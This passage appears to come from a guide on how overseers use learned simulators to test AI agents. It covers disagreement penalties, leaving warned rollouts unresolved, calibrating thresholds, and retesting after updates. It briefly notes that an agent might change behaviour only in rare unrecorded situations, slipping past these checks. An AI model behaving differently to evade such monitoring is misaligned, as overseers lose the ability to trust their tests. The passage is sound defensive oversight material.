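They then added disagreement penalties of different sizes to the same method. On 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, the average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with a small one and 57.4 with the largest. The effect varied greatly between datasets, and on one dataset of a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

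Across 33 datasets, the method without penalties was among the best on 5 of the 11 with low-quality behaviour and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by checking scores in the true environment, which an overseer often can't do. They recommend bringing penalties back where safety matters.

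This debate is about how to train an agent that scores well. A penalty doesn't help an overseer judge a finished agent, because that agent won't change its behaviour in response. If the developer penalised the agent during training for going where the models disagree, their disagreement also becomes less useful as a warning signal, because the agent has learned to go where they agree, including places where they are all wrong.

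### Declining to use a prediction

The overseer can stop a simulated rollout when a warning signal, such as disagreement between predictors, gets too high. The overseer should then count that rollout as unresolved rather than as safe or harmful.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 simulated attempts. It reaches square 10 in 20 of them, and the overseer stops another 50 because of warnings. The predicted rate of reaching square 10 is between 2 percent, if all the stopped attempts would have been safe, and 7 percent, if none would have been. The limit for approval is 5 percent, so the overseer can't approve the robot yet. If the overseer had stopped only 10 attempts, the range would be 2 to 3 percent. The overseer would still have to add the simulator's known error to this range, because the simulator can also be wrong about attempts that raised no warning.

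Ni and colleagues found that their agents learned badly if rollouts stopped too early, because the method then relied more on inflated estimates of later reward. An overseer who leaves stopped rollouts unresolved avoids this problem and can set a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold leaves more cases unresolved, and each of them needs a real test, a sandbox or a person's judgement.

The engineers can set the threshold using the first group of held-out agents. For each candidate threshold, they count how many rollouts it would stop and how many real harms it would let through without a warning. They choose the loosest threshold that lets through an acceptable number of harms, then check it once on the second group. If many harms get through at every threshold, the signal doesn't detect the errors that matter, and the overseer shouldn't rely on the absence of a warning.

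When judging a single action just before the agent takes it, the overseer needs a fallback, such as asking a person or holding still, and should check that the fallback is safe in that state. Real testing of a random sample of the approved cases is also worthwhile, because it is the only way to find mistakes that raise no warning.

### When something changes

A new version of an agent is in principle an unseen agent, but repeating the full test for every minor update would be wasteful. The engineers can start by giving the old and new versions the same recorded situations and comparing what they do. They can then run the new version in the simulator and check whether it reaches situations missing from the records or triggers more warnings. If neither check shows much difference, a small set of matched real attempts is probably enough.

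If the new version does reach situations that the simulator's data doesn't cover, the simulator needs new data from those situations, ideally including some of the agent's own supervised attempts, and then a new test on held-out agents. The same applies if the agent gains a new tool, a longer time limit or a different kind of task, even without retraining. For example, if a language model could previously only read files and can now delete them, its old records can't include any deletions.

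These checks could miss an agent that changes its behaviour only in rare situations, because the recorded situations may not include them. The overseer should therefore require a full test after any training that used the simulator or its verdicts, even if the new version looks almost identical to the old one. The overseer should also require a full test when an agent's developers can't say how they changed it.

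A change to the environment, such as a newly waxed platform, also requires new records and a new test. If the engineers retrain the simulator, they should repeat the tests for missed harms, because earlier safety results may not still hold even if the simulator's average performance improves. The smaller DreamDojo model, for example, became much better at showing ordinary tasks but worse at showing failures.

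How much evidence the overseer needs, and which result should make them stop, depends on what they are using the simulator for:

| Use | Evidence needed | Result that should stop the use |
|---|---|---|
| Previewing an action or plan | Action-swap tests in similar states, and matched attempts at least as long as the plan | A warning above the threshold, or a missed harm of the kind the preview is meant to catch |
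| Estimating how often an agent fails | Matched attempts in which held-out agents choose their own actions, with enough real harms to limit the share missed | An error above the tolerance for any kind of agent, or a range of possible rates that crosses the approval limit |
| Ranking agents | Errors for each kind of agent that are less than half the gap between the candidates | A gap smaller than that, or a winner picked from many versions without fresh real attempts |
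| Collecting people's judgements | People giving the same labels to real and simulated versions of harmful and harmless behaviour | Harms that people recognise in real attempts but not in simulated ones |
| Training an agent | Real tests of agents already trained in the simulator, and a separate way to judge the final agent | Simulated scores that keep rising while real results stall or get worse |
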